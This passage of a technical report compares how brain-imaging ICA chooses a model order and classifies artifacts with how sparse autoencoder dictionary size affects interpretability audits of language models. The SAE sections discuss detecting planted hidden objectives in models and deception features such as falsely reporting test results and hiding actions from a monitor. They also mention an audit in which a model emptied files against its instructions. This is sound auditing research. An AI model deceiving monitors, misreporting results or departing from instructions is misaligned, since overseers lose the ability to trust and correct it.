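Wylie and colleagues varied the number of components, called the order. They ran group ICA on the scans of 1,084 people from the Human Connectome Project at every order from 2 to 10 and then in steps of ten up to 300. They compared the low-order maps with published templates of seven networks. Several changes were abrupt as the order increased.

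| Model order | What appeared or disappeared |
|---|---|
| 2 | Two very broad maps, one covering visual and attention regions and the other mainly control regions of the frontal and parietal lobes |
| 4 | The somatomotor network, which handles movement and touch, appears for the first time |
| 5 | A central visual network appears alongside the existing visual network |
| 8 | The control network, a single two-sided component at order 7, now has only its right half |
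| 9 | The left half returns as a separate component |
| 10 | The somatomotor network divides into a face part and a body part |
| 30 | The first unstable component and the first one centered on white matter, the brain's wiring |
| 50 | The first component centered on the fluid around and inside the brain |

The somatomotor network is one of the best established in the brain. When two or three components were extracted, none correlated above 0.15 with the network's template, but with four components, one reached 0.56. An analyst who had stopped at three might have concluded that these 1,084 people had no such network. Wylie and colleagues showed that the data did contain it. They removed the most stable component from everyone's data, extracted two components again, and after three such rounds obtained a map that correlated with the template at 0.51.

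The missing left control network is harder to attribute to using too few components, because it disappeared when the order increased to 8. ICA recomputes the entire set of components at each order, so adding one may not preserve the others, and the best set it found at order 8 did not include the left network. A network can therefore be absent from a decomposition even though it is present at the orders immediately above and below.

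Networks also do not always divide neatly in two. The central visual network at order 5 overlapped with the older visual network, which changed shape over several orders before becoming a distinct peripheral network at order 9. Wylie and colleagues prefer "subdividing" to the usual term "splitting", because changing the number of components does not split anything in the brain.

The median stability index stayed above 0.95 up to order 300, and the mean stayed above 0.9 up to order 270. Abou-Elseoud and colleagues had far less data, so their limit of about 70 may reflect the amount of data more than the brain. The median hardly varied, so it could not identify a best order. It also obscured weak components, since every decomposition from order 30 on contained at least one unstable component, with an index of only 0.66 at order 30.

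Wylie and colleagues attribute some of this instability to networks on the point of subdividing. In some resamples such a network appears whole, in others as two halves, and the index drops because the copies no longer match. They therefore averaged each component's index with those of its closest matches at neighboring orders:

Ī = (r₀I₀ + I + r₁I₁ + r₂I₂) / (r₀ + 1 + r₁ + r₂)

I is the component's own index, I₀ is the index of its best match one step lower, and I₁ and I₂ are the indices of its two best matches one step higher. Each r is the absolute correlation between the component and that match. The average raised the lowest scores, as predicted, though some stayed low. But it would raise most low scores regardless of their cause. For example, if a component has an index of 0.66, its three matches have indices of 0.95, and its correlations are 0.95 with the lower match and 0.7 with each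 of the higher ones, the average is 0.86. That higher score may be appropriate for a network that exists at several scales, but it doesn't make the component at the chosen order any more reliable.

The artifacts at orders 30 and 50 remained after the Human Connectome Project's own cleaning. Some components at high orders were also overfitted, with nearly all their strength in one streak about three voxels wide and ten long. Both kinds were a small minority at every order, but anyone who raises the order needs a way to find them.

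### Reporting several orders, or avoiding the choice

If different numbers of components show different things, researchers can report results for more than one. The Human Connectome Project publishes decompositions with 15, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300 components. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks*, which compared the brains of men and women, calls the number of components "an analytic choice" and presents results for 15, 40 and 100, partly to test how much they depend on that choice. A difference that appears at all three is unlikely to result from choosing one particular number.

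This protects readers only if the researchers report every order they tried. Suppose there is no difference between two groups, and each analysis has a 5 percent chance of finding one by mistake. With three independent analyses, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14 percent. Analyses of the same scans are not independent, so the real figure will be lower, but trying three orders and publishing the most interesting result still makes a false finding more likely.

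Other methods try to avoid a fixed order. Snowball ICA, which Wylie and colleagues used to recover the somatomotor network, repeatedly extracts components and subtracts them from the data. This stops strong networks from crowding out weak ones, so it finds more networks than a single run of the same order. But the analyst must still choose how many components to extract in each round and needs a rule for when to stop. Subtracting a badly estimated component also removes some of the wrong signal, which damages the data for every later round.

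### Fitting new people to fixed reference networks

A third solution is to choose the order once, on a large dataset, and reuse the resulting networks. Dual regression does this in two steps. Let Ŝ be the reference maps, one per row, and X a new person's scan. Then

A = XŜᵀ(ŜŜᵀ)⁻¹
S = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀX

The first step finds the time courses that best reproduce the scan from the reference maps. The second uses those time courses to find the person's own version of each map. Each person gets the same components in the same order, and the analyst doesn't have to choose how many to use for the new scan.

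NeuroMark is a family of such references. *Identifying canonical and replicable multi‐scale intrinsic connectivity networks* (2023) describes networks extracted at model orders from 25 to 200, using scans of more than 100,000 people. In *Ultrafine brain intrinsic connectivity networks template via very-high-order independent component analysis*, Mirzaeian, Jensen and colleagues (2025) added a finer reference with an order of 500, using the 57,709 people whose scans passed quality control. They kept a component only if its stability index was at least 0.80, its average similarity between halves was at least 0.80 over 50 split-half replications, it lay mainly in gray matter, and it did not resemble a known artifact. Only 131 of the 500 components met these criteria. In such an analysis, the order sets an upper limit, and the later checks determine how many networks are reported.

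NeuroMark fits the reference to a new person with a constrained form of ICA instead of plain regression. It looks for components that are as independent as possible in that person's scan while staying similar to the reference maps. Mirzaeian and colleagues applied it to 502 people with schizophrenia and 640 without. In the patients, the cerebellum was less strongly connected to regions deep in the brain and more strongly connected to visual, movement and higher cognitive regions. The coarser NeuroMark reference had not revealed these patterns. But finer networks also require more comparisons, with 8,515 pairs to test among 131 networks compared with 190 among 20.

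A fixed reference can only return the networks it contains. If a patient has an additional network, its activity ends up in the remainder or leaks into the maps of networks it overlaps. Regression can also produce a map of a network the patient doesn't have, because it produces one for every network in the reference.

Reorganization can be even harder to see. Suppose a reference network has two halves of equal size, and in one patient the halves have become completely unrelated, with time courses a and b of equal variance. The first step of dual regression gives the average, (a + b)/2. In the second step, both halves have a regression coefficient of exactly 1 on this average, the same as in a healthy person, so the map looks intact. If the software first scales the time course to a variance of one, as some analysts prefer, both halves come out at about 0.71, which looks like one weakened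 network. An analyst could detect the problem from the larger residuals, but only by checking them. Ambrosi and Lancione raise a related concern that low fixed orders may obscure differences due to age or disease.

### Is there a right number?

Many in the field now doubt that a single correct order exists. Wylie and colleagues conclude that no order is inherently better than another, provided that the analyst removes the artifacts, because the brain is organized at many scales and each order shows one of them. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* reaches a similar conclusion from a database of published activation studies. It tests how well the networks at each order sort into groups with similar behavioral functions. Orders 20 and 70 were the most informative, but the paper does not call any order superior and recommends analyzing several.

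Majeed and Avison disagree, treating the order as a property of the data that a good method can estimate. They warn that adjusting it until the expected pattern appears defeats the purpose of a data-driven analysis. Beckmann and Smith's uniqueness theorem gives them some support, since it assumes a true number of sources. Ambrosi and Lancione take an intermediate position, arguing that the order should depend on the strength of the magnet and the spatial detail of the scan, without proposing a universal number.

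The two camps are partly answering different questions. For an artificial scan built from 15 sources, the right number of components is 15. If small groups of brain regions work together inside larger ones, there may be no single right number for the brain, and a network and its subdivisions can all be real. But the planted activation that split in two at order 50 shows that some subdivisions exist only because the analyst asked for more components. Their maps can look just as orderly as those of real subdivisions.

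An algorithm can divide a uniform area along the same line every time, so high stability does not separate the two kinds. Better evidence would be a difference that the decomposition did not use, such as one half of a network responding to a task while the other half does not. A researcher who needs only the large networks can avoid the problem by using a low order, after checking that the network of interest appears there and at the neighboring orders. A researcher who wants to make a claim about a subdivision has to use a high order and show that the boundary between the parts is a property of the brain.

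## How does dictionary size change the features an audit sees?

Dictionary size in an SAE corresponds to model order in ICA, and it raises the same problem, since the features an auditor sees depend on how many the developer allowed. Brain imagers tried to estimate the right number of components from their data, whereas SAE developers have often chosen a dictionary size to suit their computing budget.

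### How developers choose a size

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The team varied both, found the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget, and extrapolated the trend. As the budget grew, the lowest loss fell and the number of features that achieved it rose. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

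This procedure finds the best dictionary size for a given amount of computing power, so a developer with ten times as much would get a larger answer for the same model. The loss cannot identify a correct size because it penalizes only active features. Adding features that are never active leaves it unchanged, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as the dictionary grows. A dictionary with one feature for every token of the training text could in principle reconstruct each activation with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. Brain imagers can find a best number of components with the MDL score because it adds a penalty for every extra parameter.

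Measurements support this argument. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced it by 18 percent and the last by 6 percent.

A larger SAE can have a lower reconstruction error without having found more of the model's features. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and an SAE can use only one active feature to describe it. With eight evenly spaced directions, the SAE misses up to 15 percent of the point's squared length. With 16 directions it misses up to 4 percent, and with 32 up to 1 percent. The error keeps falling, although all the added directions describe the same circular feature. *Understanding sparse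 autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that such multidimensional features can cause an SAE to find far fewer real features than it has dictionary entries. The paper discusses only in a preliminary way whether this happens in practice.

*ELROND* (2026), a study of an image generator, compared dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 on the same data. The number of features that were ever active rose only about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228, while the dictionary grew 32-fold, so the researchers kept the smallest size as the most efficient. That makes sense for their purpose, but an auditor might need one of the roughly 7,700 additional features.

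### From one "San Francisco" feature to eleven

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

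Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. Many features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they were not counted as in use.

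| Dictionary size | Share not in use | Features in use | Frequency at which a feature becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion features in use to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, so it may not hold for deception, which people can describe or practice without using the word.

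A model can have a concept even when the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. The information may be spread over several features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### Are the narrower features more real?

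When features split, the narrow ones may be those the model uses, which a small dictionary blurs together, or the SAE may create them because they make its description sparser. In an early 2024 update in its online research series, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team reported no clear evidence that it had found a model's true features, or all of them. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal them.

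The second explanation follows from the loss. Suppose a model represents color and shape separately, with three values of each. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can instead have one feature for every combination. If b and s are perpendicular directions of length one, then

b + s = 1·b + 1·s = √2 · (b + s)/√2

The first description has two active features with a total strength of 2, while the second has one with a strength of 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, so the sparsity penalty favors the combination. The larger dictionary then has no feature for "blue", although the model still represents blue as before.

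Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. A drop in error meant the feature supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant the smaller SAE already represented that information and it was now counted twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so on GPT-2 they used a shortcut and counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature of the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

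Leask and colleagues found 657 features in the SAE with 1,536 features that had no close counterpart in the one with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher, so the smaller SAE was missing something. Between SAEs of the same size, 94 percent of features had a close counterpart, so most of the difference came from size rather than random initialization. These numbers depend on the threshold for counting features as close counterparts, which they lowered to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

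To test whether the features of a large dictionary have parts, they then trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 SAE. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

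This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are related to broader ones, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those broader features. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. Some of the unexplained part of the Einstein feature may be specific to him, since a model would need more than "famous German scientist" to produce the facts of his life.

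Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain more combinations, so changing the size to fix one problem tends to worsen the other. They call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several for each task. Their experiments covered two fairly small language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's, but the argument that sparsity encourages combinations does not depend on model size.

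### Nested dictionaries

Brain imagers can report networks at several model orders. The closest equivalent for SAEs is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which contains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma 2 2B with sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Apart from a term that keeps features in use, the loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

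L = ‖z − ẑ₁‖² + ‖z − ẑ₂‖² + … + ‖z − ẑ₅‖²

Here ẑ₁ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features alone, ẑ₂ from the first 6,144, and so on. An ordinary large SAE can replace a general punctuation feature with separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In the nested version, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct punctuation without the later ones, so a general feature remains useful.

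Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard TopK-type SAE, at an average of 40 active features per token. One test measured how many features it takes to identify a token's first letter.

| Measure | Nested SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Rate at which narrower features leave gaps in a general one | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

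The nested SAE also isolated individual concepts better. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most of its scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell. Training took about 50 percent longer. For an audit, a general feature with fewer gaps seems worth the small loss in reconstruction. But first letters are an easy case because anyone can check which letter a word starts with, and nobody has an equally clear standard for deception.

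The analogy with model order is also imperfect. The Human Connectome Project fits a separate decomposition at each order, so finding a network at several orders is some evidence that it is real. In a nested SAE, the large dictionary contains the small one by design, so finding the same feature at two levels is no such evidence. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features return in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

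### A dictionary shared by several models

Another solution from brain imaging is to choose one set of networks and fit each new person's data to it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a similar approach for AI models. They train one dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of four models that all read the same text. A shared encoder turns the panel's activations into one list of active features, and each model has its own decoder. Researchers label the atlas's 65,536 features once and reuse the labels in later audits.

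To attach a new model, the auditor gives it and the panel the same text and fits a linear map D from the atlas features to the new model's activations:

ĥ = D·a
r = h − ĥ

Here a is the list of atlas features computed from the panel, h is the new model's activation, and r is the part of h that the atlas cannot rebuild. The auditor then trains a second, smaller SAE on r. Its features are candidates for whatever is unusual about the new model.

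Wu and Che built two atlases from five open models, leaving out Mistral 7B in one and Qwen 2.5 7B in the other. They then planted three objectives in each omitted model, one at a time: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the second SAE by how much more active each was in answers showing the objective than in control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). On Mistral, the best-matching feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and one other model.

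The result is promising, but the comparison may favor the atlas. The two alternatives were each trained on 400 million tokens, while the second SAE was trained only on the audit and control answers. In the dessert case, 59 percent of its 17,056 tokens came from the audit answers. An SAE trained on text that often mentions a dessert brand should find a feature for that brand, with or without an atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same answers would show how much the atlas contributes. The auditors also started with prompts that brought out the hidden objective every time, whereas a real auditor may not know which prompts do that.

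Wu and Che also tested whether the features caused the planted behavior. Suppressing a combination of the six most relevant directions reduced the behavior from 100 percent of answers to zero. The control answers showed none of the behavior before or after suppression, so they do not establish that the model could still answer normally. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

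The method resembles dual regression, except that dual regression estimates the time courses from the new person's own scan, while the atlas features come from how the panel processes the text. If the atlas's deception feature is active on a passage, that describes only the panel, so the auditor needs further evidence, such as a strong connection in D or an intervention, before drawing any conclusion about the new model. The second SAE improves on common practice in brain imaging, where a patient's additional network can be left in a remainder that nobody examines.

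Both methods can miss a fault that the whole panel shares because, as Wu and Che point out, anything the whole panel shares will look normal. A common feature can also look unusual, because the atlas is incomplete. It left between 31 and 53 percent of the variance unexplained even in panel models, compared with 59 percent for Mistral and 73 percent for Qwen when they were left out of the panel. A feature found in the unexplained part may be one that every model has but that the atlas's 65,536 features did not capture. Auditors could check for this by treating a panel model as if it were new and counting the "unusual" features the second SAE finds.

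### Counting interpretable patterns

Developers sometimes describe a dictionary by how many interpretable features it contains. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025), which applied both ICA and SAEs to brain scans, shows that such a count can mean little. The study used fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs, plus predicted responses to another 120,000. It decomposed the activity of each visual region and collected the photographs for which each pattern was strongest. A pattern counted as interpretable if enough of those photographs shared one of about 1,300 concepts, such as "surfing", with an adjustment for rare concepts.

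| Method | Interpretable patterns | Concepts matched, average per person |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 8,858 | 219 |
| Single voxels | 5,905 | 86 |
| ICA | 226 | 207 |
| PCA | 76 | 78 |

The SAE produced 39 times as many interpretable patterns as ICA but matched only 6 percent more concepts. When Wasserman and colleagues limited each method to one configuration, ICA matched 18.1 percent of the listed concepts and the SAE matched 15.7 percent.

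Much of the difference in patterns comes from how many each method could produce. The SAE had four features for every voxel. ICA had only as many components as PCA needed to explain 90 to 98 percent of the variance, although each component counted twice, once for its positive side and once for its negative side. The rule for removing duplicates also matters. It discarded a pattern if its map correlated above 0.5 with the map of a better pattern. The maps of two single voxels have almost no correlation, even if the voxels respond identically, so this rule could not remove redundant voxels.

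The number of interpretable patterns can fall while the number of matched concepts rises. With measured scans alone, the SAE had 17,242 interpretable patterns but matched only 104 concepts. Adding the predicted responses roughly halved the number of patterns and doubled the number of concepts. Dictionary size had a smaller effect on concept coverage. At the strongest sparsity setting, making the SAE eight times as large raised the share of concepts matched from 22 to 25 percent.

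Counting concepts is better than counting patterns, but it has two limits. One pattern can match several related concepts, and the list of concepts came from patterns these same methods found, so it leaves out any concept they all missed. Pooling the SAE and ICA patterns raised the average to 250 concepts because each method found some that the other missed, which is a reason for auditors to use more than one kind of decomposition.

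### What happens to a "deception" feature

Suppose a small dictionary has one deception feature, which is active in 90 percent of deceptive episodes. In a larger dictionary, that feature splits into five, such as one for false reports of test results and another for hiding actions from a monitor, each active in a different 18 percent of the episodes. If an auditor searches for relevant features using pairs of example texts that involve only two of the five kinds of deception, the two features found will cover 36 percent of the episodes.

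Now the auditor finds that none of the chosen features is active in a suspicious episode. If the probability of deception was 10 percent beforehand and the features are never active by mistake, this finding lowers it to about 1 percent with the small dictionary. With the larger dictionary, the probability falls only to about 7 percent, even though that dictionary has the better reconstruction.

The auditor could monitor all five features, but each adds false alarms. If each independently flags 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, together they flag nearly 5 percent. Using only the small dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because it may have no features for rarer kinds of deception.

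Splitting can also undermine a label. A larger dictionary might divide the "guilt and shame" feature from the Mythos Preview audit into one feature for guilt and another for admitting a departure from instructions. If only the second were active when the model emptied the files, Anthropic's interpretation would lose much of its support. Auditors can therefore test a feature's label by finding the most similar features in a larger dictionary. A smaller dictionary can reveal a general feature that a search has missed.

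Once a developer has trained a large SAE, checking smaller sizes takes relatively little extra compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of features, so dictionaries a quarter and a sixteenth as large would together add about 31 percent if all three train for the same number of steps. A dictionary four times as large needs about four times as much compute, and even more training if it is to learn rarer concepts.

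## How did brain imaging tell signal components from artifacts?

After choosing the number of components, an analyst must still work out which ones belong to the process under study. *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* (Griffanti, Douaud and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier counts in which roughly 70 to 90 percent of the components from one person's brain scan were artifacts. Researchers usually remove artifacts before further analysis, so a wrong label either deletes brain activity or leaves noise that can be mistaken for it.

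### Artifacts from the body and the scanner

The table lists common artifacts from Griffanti and colleagues' guide, with the brain regions for which raters tend to mistake them.

| Source | Typical map | Typical time course | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head motion | Ring around the edge of the brain | Jumps that match the recorded head movement | |
| Large veins | Follows the vein, often along the midline at the back of the head | Slow, like brain signal | Visual cortex |
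| Arteries | Follows the vessels | Fast, with the heartbeat | Insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain |
| Fluid in and around the brain | Fills the ventricles | Follows heartbeat and breathing | Thalamus and other deep regions |
| Air next to tissue, which distorts the magnetic field | Lies where the image loses signal, above the nasal cavities | Often slow | Lower middle part of the frontal lobe |
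| Scanner hardware and settings | Stripes, or patches in evenly spaced slices | Varies | |

A component's time course can make a heartbeat look like brain signal. Brain signal in fMRI is slow, with most of its power between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, while the heart beats about once a second. A scanner that records an image every two seconds cannot correctly measure rhythms faster than 0.25 hertz, which appear instead at false, lower frequencies. A heart beating 63 times a minute completes 2.1 beats between images. This looks the same in the data as a tenth of a beat, so the heartbeat appears at 0.05 hertz, in the middle of the range for brain signal. UK Biobank, a large British health study, records an image every 0.735 seconds, so the same heartbeat appears at about 0.31 hertz, where a rater can recognize it.

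Scanner artifacts alone can produce components that could pass for physiological ones. ICA has found such components in scans of a phantom, a uniform sphere used to test the machine.

### Artifacts that ICA creates

ICA can also produce artifacts that have no source in the body or the scanner. With many dimensions and few samples, it can find a strongly non-Gaussian direction in pure noise by singling out one sample. Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário called these artifacts "spikes and bumps" in 1999.

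Suppose the data are whitened Gaussian noise with p dimensions and n samples. Along the direction that points at one sample, that sample has a value of about √p, while the others have ordinary values. Its fourth power is p², so the kurtosis along this direction is roughly

kurtosis ≈ p²/n

With 100 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the spike's kurtosis is about 10, even though the data contain no sources. A real source with a two-sided exponential distribution, a common model for sparse signals, has a kurtosis of 3, so an algorithm that maximizes kurtosis would select the spike over the source. With 100,000 samples, the spike's kurtosis falls to 0.1. The number of samples needed to avoid this error therefore grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

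Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, showed both effects in artificial signals and in MEG recordings. Spikes appeared when there were too few samples or a lot of noise. Broader bumps appeared when slow fluctuations dominated the data, because neighboring samples then rise and fall together. They consider bumps the more serious problem because they can't be avoided within the strict ICA model. Bumps are probably also harder to recognize, because a brief brain response can have a similar shape.

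In fMRI the samples are voxels, so a spike appears as a small spot or streak on the map, like the streaks Wylie and colleagues found at high model orders. Random restarts may not expose such a component, because every run can converge on the same extreme sample. Bootstrapping is a better test because each resample has about a 37 percent chance of leaving out any given sample.

### Sorting components by hand

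Visual inspection remains the standard against which researchers judge other methods. In 2010 Kelly and colleagues published a detailed procedure, *Visual inspection of independent components*, and raters using it agreed 96 percent of the time. They judged each component mainly by its map and checked the time course and its frequencies when in doubt. Griffanti and colleagues recommend always checking all three, in that order. A signal component should lie in gray matter, which contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, and away from large veins, white matter and fluid. Its time course should have no sudden jumps, and most of its power should be at low frequencies.

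The rater also varies the threshold above which the software displays a voxel. For example, a slow component at the back of the head could come from the visual cortex or from the sagittal sinus, a vein that runs along the midline. Raising the threshold leaves only the strongest voxels. The component probably comes from the visual cortex if these voxels lie in gray matter, often on both sides, and from the vein if they lie outside the brain.

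Much of a 96 percent agreement rate could be due to chance, because most components are artifacts. If two raters each labeled 88 percent of components as artifacts at random, they would still agree on 79 percent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement, and here it would be about 0.81. That is still good, but in a scan with 100 components, of which only about 12 are signal, the raters would disagree about four. Two people who learned the same rules can also make the same mistakes, and Griffanti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute ground truth. Soghoyan, Ledovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *A Toolbox and Crowdsourcing Platform for Automatic Labeling of Independent Components* that experts often disagree about components from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp.

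Hand sorting is also slow. *An automated method for identifying artifact in independent component analysis* cites an estimate by Kelly and colleagues of about 37 minutes per 100 components. The Human Connectome Project scanned each person four times and allowed up to 250 components per scan, so sorting one person's components could take a rater six hours. At that rate, sorting the components of a thousand people would take about three years of full-time work.

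### FIX, a classifier trained on expert labels

Salimi-Khorshidi, Douaud and colleagues (2014) introduced the program FIX in *Automatic denoising of functional MRI data*. FIX computes more than 180 measures for each component, including the share of the map on the brain's edge, the overlap with major veins, the largest jump in the time course, the power in several frequency bands and the correlation with 24 measures of head motion. It then runs five types of classifier on each of six versions of these measures, such as the spatial ones alone or a selection of the most informative ones. A final classifier combines the resulting 30 probabilities into one score.

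FIX learns from components that experts have labeled. It scores each component and keeps those that score above a threshold the user sets. The table shows its average performance on Human Connectome Project scans. The last two columns apply these rates to a scan with 25 signal components and 225 artifacts.

| Threshold | Signal kept | Artifacts removed | Signal components lost | Artifacts left in |
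|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.03 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 97.4% | 99.7% | 0.65 | 0.7 |

Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5 to 10. They tested FIX on people left out of its training data, which shows that it had not just memorized individuals. But everyone in the project had the same type of scan, so the test could not show how FIX would perform on other types. The abstract of *Automatic denoising of functional MRI data* reports an accuracy of about 95 percent on conventional scans.

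Classification is harder when patients differ from the training group. In *Impact of automated ICA-based denoising of fMRI data in acute stroke patients*, FIX with its generic training misclassified components and removed real signal, whereas a version trained on stroke patients improved the data. Retraining does not always restore the original accuracy. In another stroke study, *A novel approach for assessing hypoperfusion in stroke*, FIX trained on 20 of the study's own scans correctly classified 90.9 percent of signal components and 84.6 percent of artifacts. It did better in *Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis*, where training on 15 infants gave median rates of 100 and 95 percent. FMRIB, the Oxford center that developed FIX, supplies ready-made training files but recommends that users train FIX on their own data.

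Researchers preparing the labels for the Human Connectome Project rechecked components on which the classifier and the human rater disagreed. Griffanti and colleagues report that this caught a number of clerical errors. It could not catch errors that the rater and the classifier both made, so agreement between them may overstate how accurate either is.

### Fixed rules and crowd labels

ICA-AROMA, which Pruim and colleagues introduced in 2015, is much simpler. It looks only for head motion and uses four measures: high-frequency content, correlation with the recorded head movement, and the shares of the map that lie on the brain's edge and in fluid. Its rules are fixed, so users do not have to label or train anything, but the rules still depend on the scans they were designed for. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* (2025) did not apply ICA-AROMA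 to Human Connectome Project data because the method's developers had trained it on scans recorded one slice at a time, while the project's scanner records several at once. On two other datasets, the researchers ran it ten times because the components and the cleaned data could change from run to run.

*ICLabel* (Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig, 2019) describes a neural network that classifies EEG components. The network gives each component a probability for each of seven classes: brain, muscle, eye, heart, electrical line noise, faulty channel, and other. Its inputs are the component's scalp pattern, frequency spectrum and autocorrelation, which measures how strongly the time course resembles a delayed copy of itself.

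The training labels came from a website where more than 250 people, most of unknown skill, suggested over 34,000 labels for about 8,000 components. An algorithm combined the suggestions, giving more weight to people who tended to agree with others. This produced usable labels for 5,937 components, some of them mixed, such as mostly brain with some line noise.

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues then had six experts label 130 components from ten recordings that were not in the training set. The recordings came from five studies with different tasks, equipment and even ICA algorithms, so this was a better test of transfer than leaving out one person from a uniform dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average share of correct labels across the C classes:

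balanced accuracy = (1/C) × Σ (correct in class i / total in class i)

ICLabel scored 0.84 when it only had to separate brain components from all others, slightly below the 0.87 of an older and slower classifier. With all seven classes it scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The 0.60 is uncertain because the experts identified only one heart component, so whether ICLabel classified it correctly determines a seventh of the score.

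ICLabel's probabilities give more information than a single label would. Suppose it gives a component a 45 percent probability of being brain, 40 percent of being muscle and 15 percent of being eye. Brain is the most likely class, but the total probability of an artifact is 55 percent. The probabilities can still be wrong for people unlike those in the training data. *Minimum data requirements and automated preprocessing for reliable EEG biomarkers* (2026) warns that the training recordings came mostly from adults, so ICLabel may put children's brain components in the "other" class. The researchers therefore used ICLabel only to find eye and muscle artifacts, which look similar at all ages.

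### Comparing the programs with human raters

In *CICADA*, Dodd, McHugo and colleagues (2025) turned Griffanti and colleagues' guidelines into a program of the same name and compared it with FIX and ICA-AROMA. They used three datasets, two from people with schizophrenia who moved a lot and one from healthy people who moved little. In each dataset, two raters labeled the components of 30 scans, and a third person settled their disagreements. Against these final labels, CICADA was 97.9 percent accurate, FIX 92.9 percent and ICA-AROMA 83.8 percent. The individual raters averaged 98.5 percent.

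These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because most components are artifacts. CICADA ranks components by how likely they are to be signal, and on average all the signal components were among the first 14.5 of 77. At least 81 percent of the components were therefore artifacts, and a program that labeled everything an artifact would have scored at least that high. ICA-AROMA barely exceeds this baseline, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because its developers meant it to find only motion-related artifacts. FIX had only ten training scans per dataset, the recommended minimum, and Dodd and colleagues expect more would have helped.

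The human accuracy score also measures only how often the two raters agreed. The final label matched both raters when they agreed and one of them when they disagreed, so an average accuracy of 98.5 percent means that they disagreed on about 3 percent of components. If both raters mislabeled a component, it counted as correct.

### A physical test

These programs judge components largely by appearance, and researchers check them against people who do the same. Kundu and colleagues developed an alternative, multi-echo ICA, based on how the scanner's signal fades. After each radio pulse, the scanner measures the signal at three or more delays, or echo times (TE):

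S = S₀ · e^(−R·TE)

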